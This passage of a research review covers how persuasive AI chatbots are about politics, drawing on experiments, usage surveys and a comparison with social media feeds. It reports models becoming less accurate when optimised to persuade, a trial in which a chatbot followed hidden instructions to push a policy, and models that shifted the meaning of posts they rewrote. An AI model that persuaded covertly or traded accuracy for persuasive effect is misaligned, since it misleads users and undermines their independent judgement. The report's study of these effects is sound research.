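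These figures measure the share of people on the persuader's side, so they can't be compared with movements on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also had more time, and typically wrote over 600 words in a conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment shows which format is more persuasive to people willing to listen, but a campaign may find it much easier to get people to watch a short video.

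The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models that were then among the most advanced. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 moved 14.5%, Gemini 3 moved 13.6% and Grok 4 moved 10.7%. The order was the same on immigration, but those estimates were much less certain. All four models would argue for either side, and the researchers recorded only one refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

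Every model moved people further toward the position Democrats tend to hold than toward the Republican one. Claude shifted people 26.2 percentage points toward the Democratic position and 11.8 points toward the Republican one. Chen and colleagues had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view, so the two figures come from different groups. The models may be better at arguing for the left, or the people who started on the conservative side of these two questions may have been easier to move.

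### Chatbots and expert persuaders

A campaign can also hire people to hold these conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders on ten British policy issues. The conversations were all in writing and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured their effects against those of a non-political chat with an AI.

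| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with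 24–34% for the human groups.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so labelling the AI can't explain the result. But the format may have favoured the AI. Canvassers who were used to speaking to people had to type every message, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. People may listen more to a friend or a doctor, or respond differently face to face.

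The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give small sums of money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating is a real action, but participants were giving up at most £1 that they hadn't expected to receive, so we can infer little from this result about large donations or votes.

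### What makes a chatbot persuasive

People often worry that an AI will persuade them by learning their psychological weak points. The 2025 British experiment compared this with several other possible sources of persuasive power.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
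| Training aimed at persuasion, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same kind of training, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

To isolate the effect of model size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave openly available models of very different sizes the same basic training in conversation. The larger models were more persuasive. Among commercial models, which companies train in different and mostly secret ways, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. That difference is larger than the gain the researchers forecast from using a hundred times as much computing.

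The persuasion training used a second model to predict which reply would change the person's mind most. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this training raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive chatbots will therefore be hard to restrict to a few large companies. Another method, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations, had no detectable effect.

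Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much attention politicians and journalists have paid to targeted messages. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. None of the methods for using this information added more than a point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to make only arguments with broad appeal, and these were about as persuasive as the others. Personal details may add little because a chatbot can already respond to what the user says in the conversation. Memory may therefore affect which side a chatbot takes with a user more than how persuasive its arguments are.

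Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared eight styles of persuasion. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Fitting an argument to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, which relies on asking open questions and listening. Both methods were designed for human persuaders and may work less well when a machine uses them.

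### The number of facts

The most persuasive styles were also the ones in which models made the most factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across conditions. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so this is a correlation.

In their comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a more direct test by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Shorter replies lose more than information, but participants' ratings suggest that information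 mattered most. Ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much people learned from it fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues forbade chatbots to use facts and evidence. The chatbots mostly told stories instead and persuaded people much less. One of the study's reviewers objected that the instruction, which also ruled out critical thinking, was "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues similarly argue that forbidding facts may make a model worse at everything. If so, the drop in persuasion would not show how much the facts themselves contribute.

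Chen and colleagues also found that adding facts does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the British experiment and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change opinions more than others. Opinions changed much more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who is already being persuaded.

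These results are compatible if recent models already use plenty of facts without being asked. In the Polish experiment, a chatbot with no advice on how to persuade used much the same strategies as one with detailed advice, and was about as effective. Telling such a model to add more evidence could then crowd out other useful strategies, such as appeals to fairness, while removing the facts would still make it less persuasive.

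### Accuracy suffers

Most claims that chatbots made while persuading people were true. In the British experiment, 81% of 466,769 fact-checked claims were rated more accurate than not. But the conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than those of the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.

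Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on both this project and the election study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

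The false claims seem to be a side effect of the persuasion rather than its source. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues likewise found no link between a chatbot's accuracy and how much it persuaded people. So a campaign would gain little by telling its chatbot to lie, but would also lose few votes if the chatbot got things wrong.

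Participants were poor at noticing errors. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were about as likely as others to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Rand points out that a chatbot can also mislead without making a false claim, by leaving things out.

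In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people supported this finding, and tests of 12 models' opening messages for Harris and Trump showed the same pattern. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models' knowledge is imbalanced. Rand's colleague Gordon Pennycook compares the pattern with social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information. A model trained on such posts might repeat their errors when arguing for the same side, but neither explanation has been tested.

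### How quickly the effect fades

Many people who change their minds later change them back, at least partly. In the British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a little over a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

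A lasting change of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute chat is still notable, and people were unlikely to have produced it just by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. For an election, the timing of a conversation matters more, because an effect that shrinks by two-thirds in a month could still be close to full size if the chat happens the day before the vote.

These experiments can't show what happens when people return to the same chatbot many times. Repeated conversations might renew or strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop listening. Finding out requires a longer field experiment, such as one that ran for eight weeks.

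### Influence without an instruction to persuade

The chatbots in all of these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one without such instructions, though it may still have a political tilt.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal instructions, conservative instructions or neither, and did not tell them it might be biased. In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the second, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and asked the chatbot for feedback on their plans.

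The slanted chatbots influenced people from both parties. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. On the obscure topics, the conservative version reduced support for liberal policies among both Democrats and Republicans.

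In the first task, people mostly used the chatbot to look up information. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. They therefore encountered the slant in what looked like background information. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion. Participants who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not, while those who knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

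These chatbots were much more slanted than ordinary ones, because the researchers had also told them which side to take on each subject. The version without political instructions, which is closer to what most people use, also changed opinions. On subjects that liberals tend to support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. This could be a result of the model's tilt, but people might also like some policies more simply because they learned what they do. One of the subjects, for example, was the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against wildlife trafficking.

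*Hidden Persuaders*, the 2024 paper that found a preference for Joe Biden in many models, also tested whether this lean affects voters. 935 registered American voters discussed Biden and Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had instructions to persuade them. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the chatbot's lean from the effect of spending several minutes thinking about the candidates.

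By contrast, the standard models that Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on political attitudes, and the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The evidence that ordinary tilt changes attitudes is therefore weaker than the evidence that deliberate persuasion does. A mild tilt probably matters most on subjects that people know little about, where the chatbot's account may be the first they have heard.

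### When people think the chatbot is against them

Politicians increasingly accuse chatbots of bias, and these accusations could make chatbots less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1 tried to change each participant's mind about such a belief in three rounds of messages.

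Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the other side of politics. The strongest version also described the possible political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed him with a politician from the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 without a warning and by 0.86, or 28% less, with the strongest one. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest one.

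The warning made people write longer messages and argue harder, but they did not become noticeably more dismissive. They also trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. The effect did not differ reliably between Democrats and Republicans.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Fisher and colleagues that people who noticed a bias changed their views just as much as those who didn't. But their participants had to notice the bias themselves, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned warnings before the conversation, so their result is better evidence that suspicion weakens persuasion. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after a warning that directly attacked the chatbot's neutrality. The effect might shrink further if people heard from their own party for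 years that a chatbot was an opponent.

A user who distrusts a chatbot is less likely to be misled by it, but also less likely to accept its corrections. The warning in this experiment made people keep beliefs that most economists consider wrong, even though the chatbot had instructions to be truthful.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots have also used facts to weaken false beliefs that many researchers thought were nearly immune to evidence. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell, even among people who seemed firmly convinced. Lin and colleagues say that the effect was about as large as the ones they found in Canada and Poland, and that it came specifically from the facts and evidence.

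Waldron describes a later experiment in which the AI's arguments still weakened such beliefs when participants believed they were talking to a human specialist. The effect therefore seems to come from the arguments themselves rather than from deference to a machine that people assumed was objective.

Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as they did in a 2026 experiment cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. A persuasive chatbot's effect on someone's judgement depends on whether its claims are true, which users have shown little ability to check during a conversation, and on what they would have heard otherwise. A voter who would have relied on a misleading advertisement may be better informed after talking to a chatbot that gets four claims in five right, but one who would have read a careful newspaper report may be worse informed.

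## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In survey experiments on persuasion, researchers make sure the conversation happens, so they measure its effect only on people who have it. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home to plan dinners or fix a spreadsheet may go months without mentioning the minimum wage. If a conversation changes the minds of 20% of people who oppose raising the minimum wage, but only one opponent in 50 ever has it, opposition falls by 0.4%. The effect on the whole public therefore depends on how often these conversations happen as well as how persuasive they are.

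### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both in the same group of people. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features like those of the major brands, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. 4,423 people enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

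For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of the people in this second group to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn. About four-fifths of each group took that survey.

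The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers picked UBI partly because it touches many everyday subjects and partly because they expected few Americans to have firm opinions about it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

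| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, toward the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
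| Rise in users' sense that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

One conversation in which the chatbot argued openly changed views about ten times as much as eight weeks of subtle argument. The 0.034 SD effect was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change in support could easily be zero. The researchers also asked about UBI every week and detected no effect in any survey, nor any sign that one was building up.

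### Why so little got through

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter an argument about universal basic income (UBI), but after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Support for UBI was easier to fit into conversations than opposition, so people with the supportive version had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 for those with the opposing version.

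Limited exposure to the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the weak result. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had received at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If these additional people account for the whole average effect of 0.034 SD, dividing it by that increase gives an average effect of about 0.068 SD among them, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

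A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument, and the quiet method's effect also had longer to fade. People answered questions about UBI right after the open conversation, but a quiet remark might have come weeks before the final survey. Among participants who, in the 24 hours before that survey, had discussed a subject that gave the chatbot an opening, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 SD. The comparison is rough because participants selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. Taken at face value, it suggests that the weaker message cut the effect to about two-fifths, fading halved it, and the fact that only about half the group received an argument halved it again, which together account for the tenfold gap.

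The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade each person. The third with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so this is weak evidence about what daily repetition would do.

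In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation. Hidden instructions can evidently shift opinions too when someone other than the user chooses the topic. Before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a version instructed to stress social media's benefits for mental health moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically detectable.

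### What users noticed, and what the trial leaves open

People who had the quietly persuasive chatbot were a little more likely to call it biased, and a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since a chatbot that argued more forcefully would persuade more people but also put more of them off. The deterrent looks weak at the level of persuasion tested. Perceived persuasion rose by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and the group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent as many messages. However, the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so the trial can't show whether dissatisfied customers would have left.

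In some ways the trial made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The payments and suggested topics created opportunities for it, and UBI stirred party loyalties less than abortion or a presidential race would, because politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues.

A determined company could also go further than the researchers did by training the model to persuade instead of only adding instructions, feeding it slanted sources, or starting with users who had relied on it for years. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The initial effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long either kind of influence on UBI lasted.

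The trial is the best available evidence on whether a company could secretly move public opinion on one issue, and it suggests that a restrained attempt would barely do so. It is weaker evidence about people who bring up politics themselves, because the chatbot then doesn't have to introduce the subject.

### How often politics comes up

Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. According to Velez and colleagues, who cite the analysis, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. More broadly, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Velez and colleagues' own service, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

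Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* covers April and May of the same year. Politics and public records were the main subject of about half a percent of American conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. That 3% is about 0.015% of all American conversations, which is consistent with the September figure.

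These shares come from one company with a fairly small audience. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in April 2026. ChatGPT has many more users, and they may talk about politics more or less often than Claude users do.

Even if only a small share of conversations are about the election, many people can still have one. If each user had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each conversation had an independent 0.51% chance of being about the election, about one user in three would have at least one on the subject. The true proportion is probably lower, because these conversations will be concentrated among people who follow politics.

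### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics vary widely. Van Green reported 8% of American adults, from a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 21%, from an AP-NORC poll in late September. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* gives 15%, from a Change Research poll in May. Verasight found in March that about 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who did. In Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 13% of eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election.

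| Source | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green | Were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Had used one for political information relevant to their vote (UK, 2024) | 13% |
| Caucus AI | Were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Labow | Had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
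| Verasight | Used chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics | Up to 44% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked about something people were doing at the time, whereas the AP-NORC figure includes people who only planned to do it, and people often don't follow through on their plans. AP-NORC also asked about "AI", which could include the summaries that search engines put above their results. Verasight asked about politics in general, not an election specifically. About a quarter of its respondents used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, which could be a claim about tariffs or a foreign war.

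The share of people who report getting political information from chatbots can depend on how the question is asked. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people where they had got political information in the four weeks before the British election, 9% chose chatbots and 54% chose television. When they asked about specific uses of chatbots, the share rose to 13%. People may not think of a quick question to ChatGPT as a source of political information unless they are asked about it directly.

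Some of the largest percentages describe only part of the public, so quoting them as shares of all voters overstates the reach of chatbots. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) notes that 40% of that 8% had asked for suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which is about 3% of all adults. Likewise, the British 13% was 32% of chatbot users.

Pew's 8% is the most reliable figure for how many people consult a chatbot about an election, because Pew asked a randomly recruited national panel about their current behaviour shortly before the vote. The broader figures are a better guide to how many people could encounter a chatbot's ordinary political tilt while asking about something in the news.

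### Learning about politics from a chatbot

People who bring up politics with chatbots mostly want information, so what they learn matters as well as whether they change their views. Luettgau and colleagues studied learning among 1,147 UK residents, using four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an ordinary search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four subjects, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison.

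Researching a subject made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users finished 6–10% faster. Participants also moved toward progressive views on the subjects they had researched, by about the same amount with either tool. A leftward shift after talking to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of the chatbot's tilt unless researchers know what people would have concluded from looking the subject up another way.

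In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, some versions of GPT-4o were instructed to persuade the user or to agree with them. These versions changed beliefs no more than the standard one did. Survey experiments on persuasion have found large effects, but the participants in this experiment were collecting facts, and a chatbot arguing for one side can still supply plenty of them. Users with a question of their own may be harder to steer than those who have agreed to a debate.

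The study is dated because chatbots and search engines have become more alike since 2024, when chatbots often couldn't search the web. Search engines now put AI summaries at the top of their results. The study also excluded models with a reputation for strong political bias. But its result is still useful evidence against the assumption that a public must become less informed when it moves from search engines to chatbots.

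### A rough estimate

A simple multiplication shows how a large effect on individuals can shrink across an electorate:

shift in the vote = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

If 10% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, each conversation moves support by 21 percentage points, and a third of the effect lasts until voting day, overall support would shift by 0.10 × 21 × ⅓, or 0.7 percentage points.

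All three inputs are assumptions, and changing any of them can change the result a great deal. The 10% is slightly above Pew's figure for using chatbots for election information, but hardly any of those people have a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to change their vote. The 21 points come from a single open conversation about UBI, a subject on which opinions are unusually weakly held. The one-third is roughly the share of the effect that remained a month after conversations about Harris and Trump in 2024.

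| Changed assumption | Shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| Everyone has the conversation just before voting, so nothing fades | 2.1 points |
| Chatbots reach 40% of voters | 2.8 points |
| Half of those reached already agree, so the conversation can't win them over | 0.35 points |
| The immediate effect is 2 points, as it was on voting intentions in the US presidential experiment | 0.07 points |

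The calculation also assumes that every chatbot argues for the same side. If equally persuasive chatbots argue for opposite sides to equal numbers of similar people, the shifts cancel out in the total vote. If 60% of the conversations favour one side and 40% the other, the net shift is 20% of 0.7 points, or 0.14 points. In both cases, some voters still change their minds in each direction.

The calculation differs for quiet influence, because the 1-point effect in the eight-week trial already accounts for people the argument never reached. ChatGPT is used by 44% of American adults. If a product that popular had the same effect on all its users, the average shift across American adults would be about 0.4 points. The 1-point figure is too uncertain to rely on, but the calculation illustrates how a weak method with a huge audience could match a strong one that reaches few people.

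### What could make the estimate too low

Reach is the input most likely to grow. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. Elections also increase political use. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of Claude conversations by about 20%. But that share has not clearly risen from one election to the next. In Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity was below 0.5% of use for most of that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. Growth in political use may therefore come mainly from more people using chatbots in general.

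A small shift can decide a close election. When voters switch sides, a change of 0.7 points in one side's share changes the gap between the sides by 1.4 points. A ballot measure heading for defeat with 49.5% of the vote would pass with 50.2%. Velez and colleagues warn that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close contest. It would be very hard to show afterwards that a chatbot had changed the result, because many other things also move a vote by that much.

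A chatbot could also influence people on many issues at once. A company using one to push a single policy has to wait for a relevant conversation, whereas a general lean to the left or right could affect any political answer. In Anthropic's September figures, conversations touching on politics or social issues were about 11 times as common as those about elections. Small shifts in people's views on taxes, policing and immigration might together change how they vote, but they might not, since many people choose a party first and adopt its policies later. No experiment has tracked the effects of a broad, mild tilt in ordinary use for long enough to find out.

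The average is least informative for people who ask for voting advice. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults said they had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to, and Pew's narrower figure works out to about 3%. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his principles, and it compared the candidates against them. When it found little about one Senate candidate's views on immigration, it did not assume that she held the usual Democratic ones.

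Chatbots sometimes recommend a candidate by name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in a mayoral primary asked Claude how to do it, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. She had already chosen the goal, so this was more tactical advice than persuasion. Such recommendations seem to be uncommon. When Princeton researchers requested voting advice through people's own ChatGPT accounts, ChatGPT very rarely gave an outright endorsement.

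Chatbots may matter most in local races. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for contests low on the ballot, which get little news coverage. Voters have already heard a lot about presidential candidates, but a chatbot's paragraph may be all they read about a candidate for county council. Local races are also often decided by a small number of votes.

Researchers don't yet know whether people who ask chatbots about politics are easier or harder to influence than average. Velez and colleagues expect them to be harder to influence, because they tend to be the most engaged and the most settled in their views. A reader commenting on the Free Systems article suggests the opposite, that people ask about things they are unsure of and so give more weight to the answer. Both could be true of the same voter, who may have already decided how to vote for Senate but still be looking up the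 school board candidates.

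## How a chatbot conversation differs from a social media feed

Many fears about chatbots come from experience with social media, which many people blame for making politics angrier, but the two work differently. A café owner who opens a social network may see a stranger's furious post about a minimum wage bill without looking for it, but she normally has to ask a chatbot for its account of the bill.

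### The two systems part by part

| | Social media feed | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What the company optimises | Predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time | Mostly raters' judgements and success at tasks, sometimes users' ratings |
| Who writes the content | Other people and organisations | The model, partly from text it retrieves |
| Who starts the exchange | The platform, by choosing what appears | Usually the user, by asking |
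| Who can see and answer it | Often anyone on the platform | Normally only the user |
| How long it lasts | Seconds per post, many times a day | Minutes on one subject, much less often |
| How it adapts | It selects different posts, based on past behaviour | It produces a new answer to what the user has just written |

A commentary in Asia Times describes spreading division on social media as a form of entrepreneurship, since even 10,000 followers is more attention than most people would otherwise get in their lives. A chatbot's answer doesn't earn anyone followers, though the company behind the chatbot may still benefit.

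Feeds also expose people to politics far more often than chatbots do. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied American users of X who had at least some politics in their feeds. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, and on average about a third of posts concerned politics or social issues, which suggests around 30 political posts a day. Fewer than 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on these subjects in September 2026. However, a political conversation with a chatbot can stay on one question for ten minutes.

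A feed can only show posts that already exist. If nobody has written a good answer to the café owner's worry about her payroll, the feed can't show her one, but a chatbot can write one on the spot.

Chatbots and social media increasingly overlap. Grok answers questions publicly on X, where other users can dispute its replies. People also use language models to help write their posts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the original meaning (*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*). A model's tilt could therefore reach people who never use a chatbot, through posts that look like the independent opinions of many humans.

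### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is to react to each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that Twitter, as X was then called, predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. They included replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform can combine such predictions by giving each kind of engagement a weight and adding up the results:

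score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

Suppose a reply has a weight of 10 and a share has a weight of 5. A calm explanation of the wage bill, with a 1% chance of each, scores 0.15. An insult aimed at the bill's supporters, with a 5% chance of a reply and a 2% chance of a share, scores 0.6 and appears first. The numbers are invented, but they show how a feed can favour hostility without anyone at the company intending it, because an angry reply can count as much as a grateful one.

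Angry posts might also be common in a feed because people follow angry accounts. To separate the two explanations, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

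Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 SD. Its political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 SD. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the ranking favored political tweets that they reacted to, and they said they liked these less than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

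Ranking posts by what people say they want to see might not solve the problem. When the researchers rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that user had said they wanted, the feed became less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But it became less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because fewer tweets attacked the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

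### From angry posts to changed attitudes

A bad feeling after reading one tweet may not last. Piccardi and colleagues looked for longer effects by reordering people's feeds on X during the summer before the 2024 US election. They used a browser extension to intercept each feed, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

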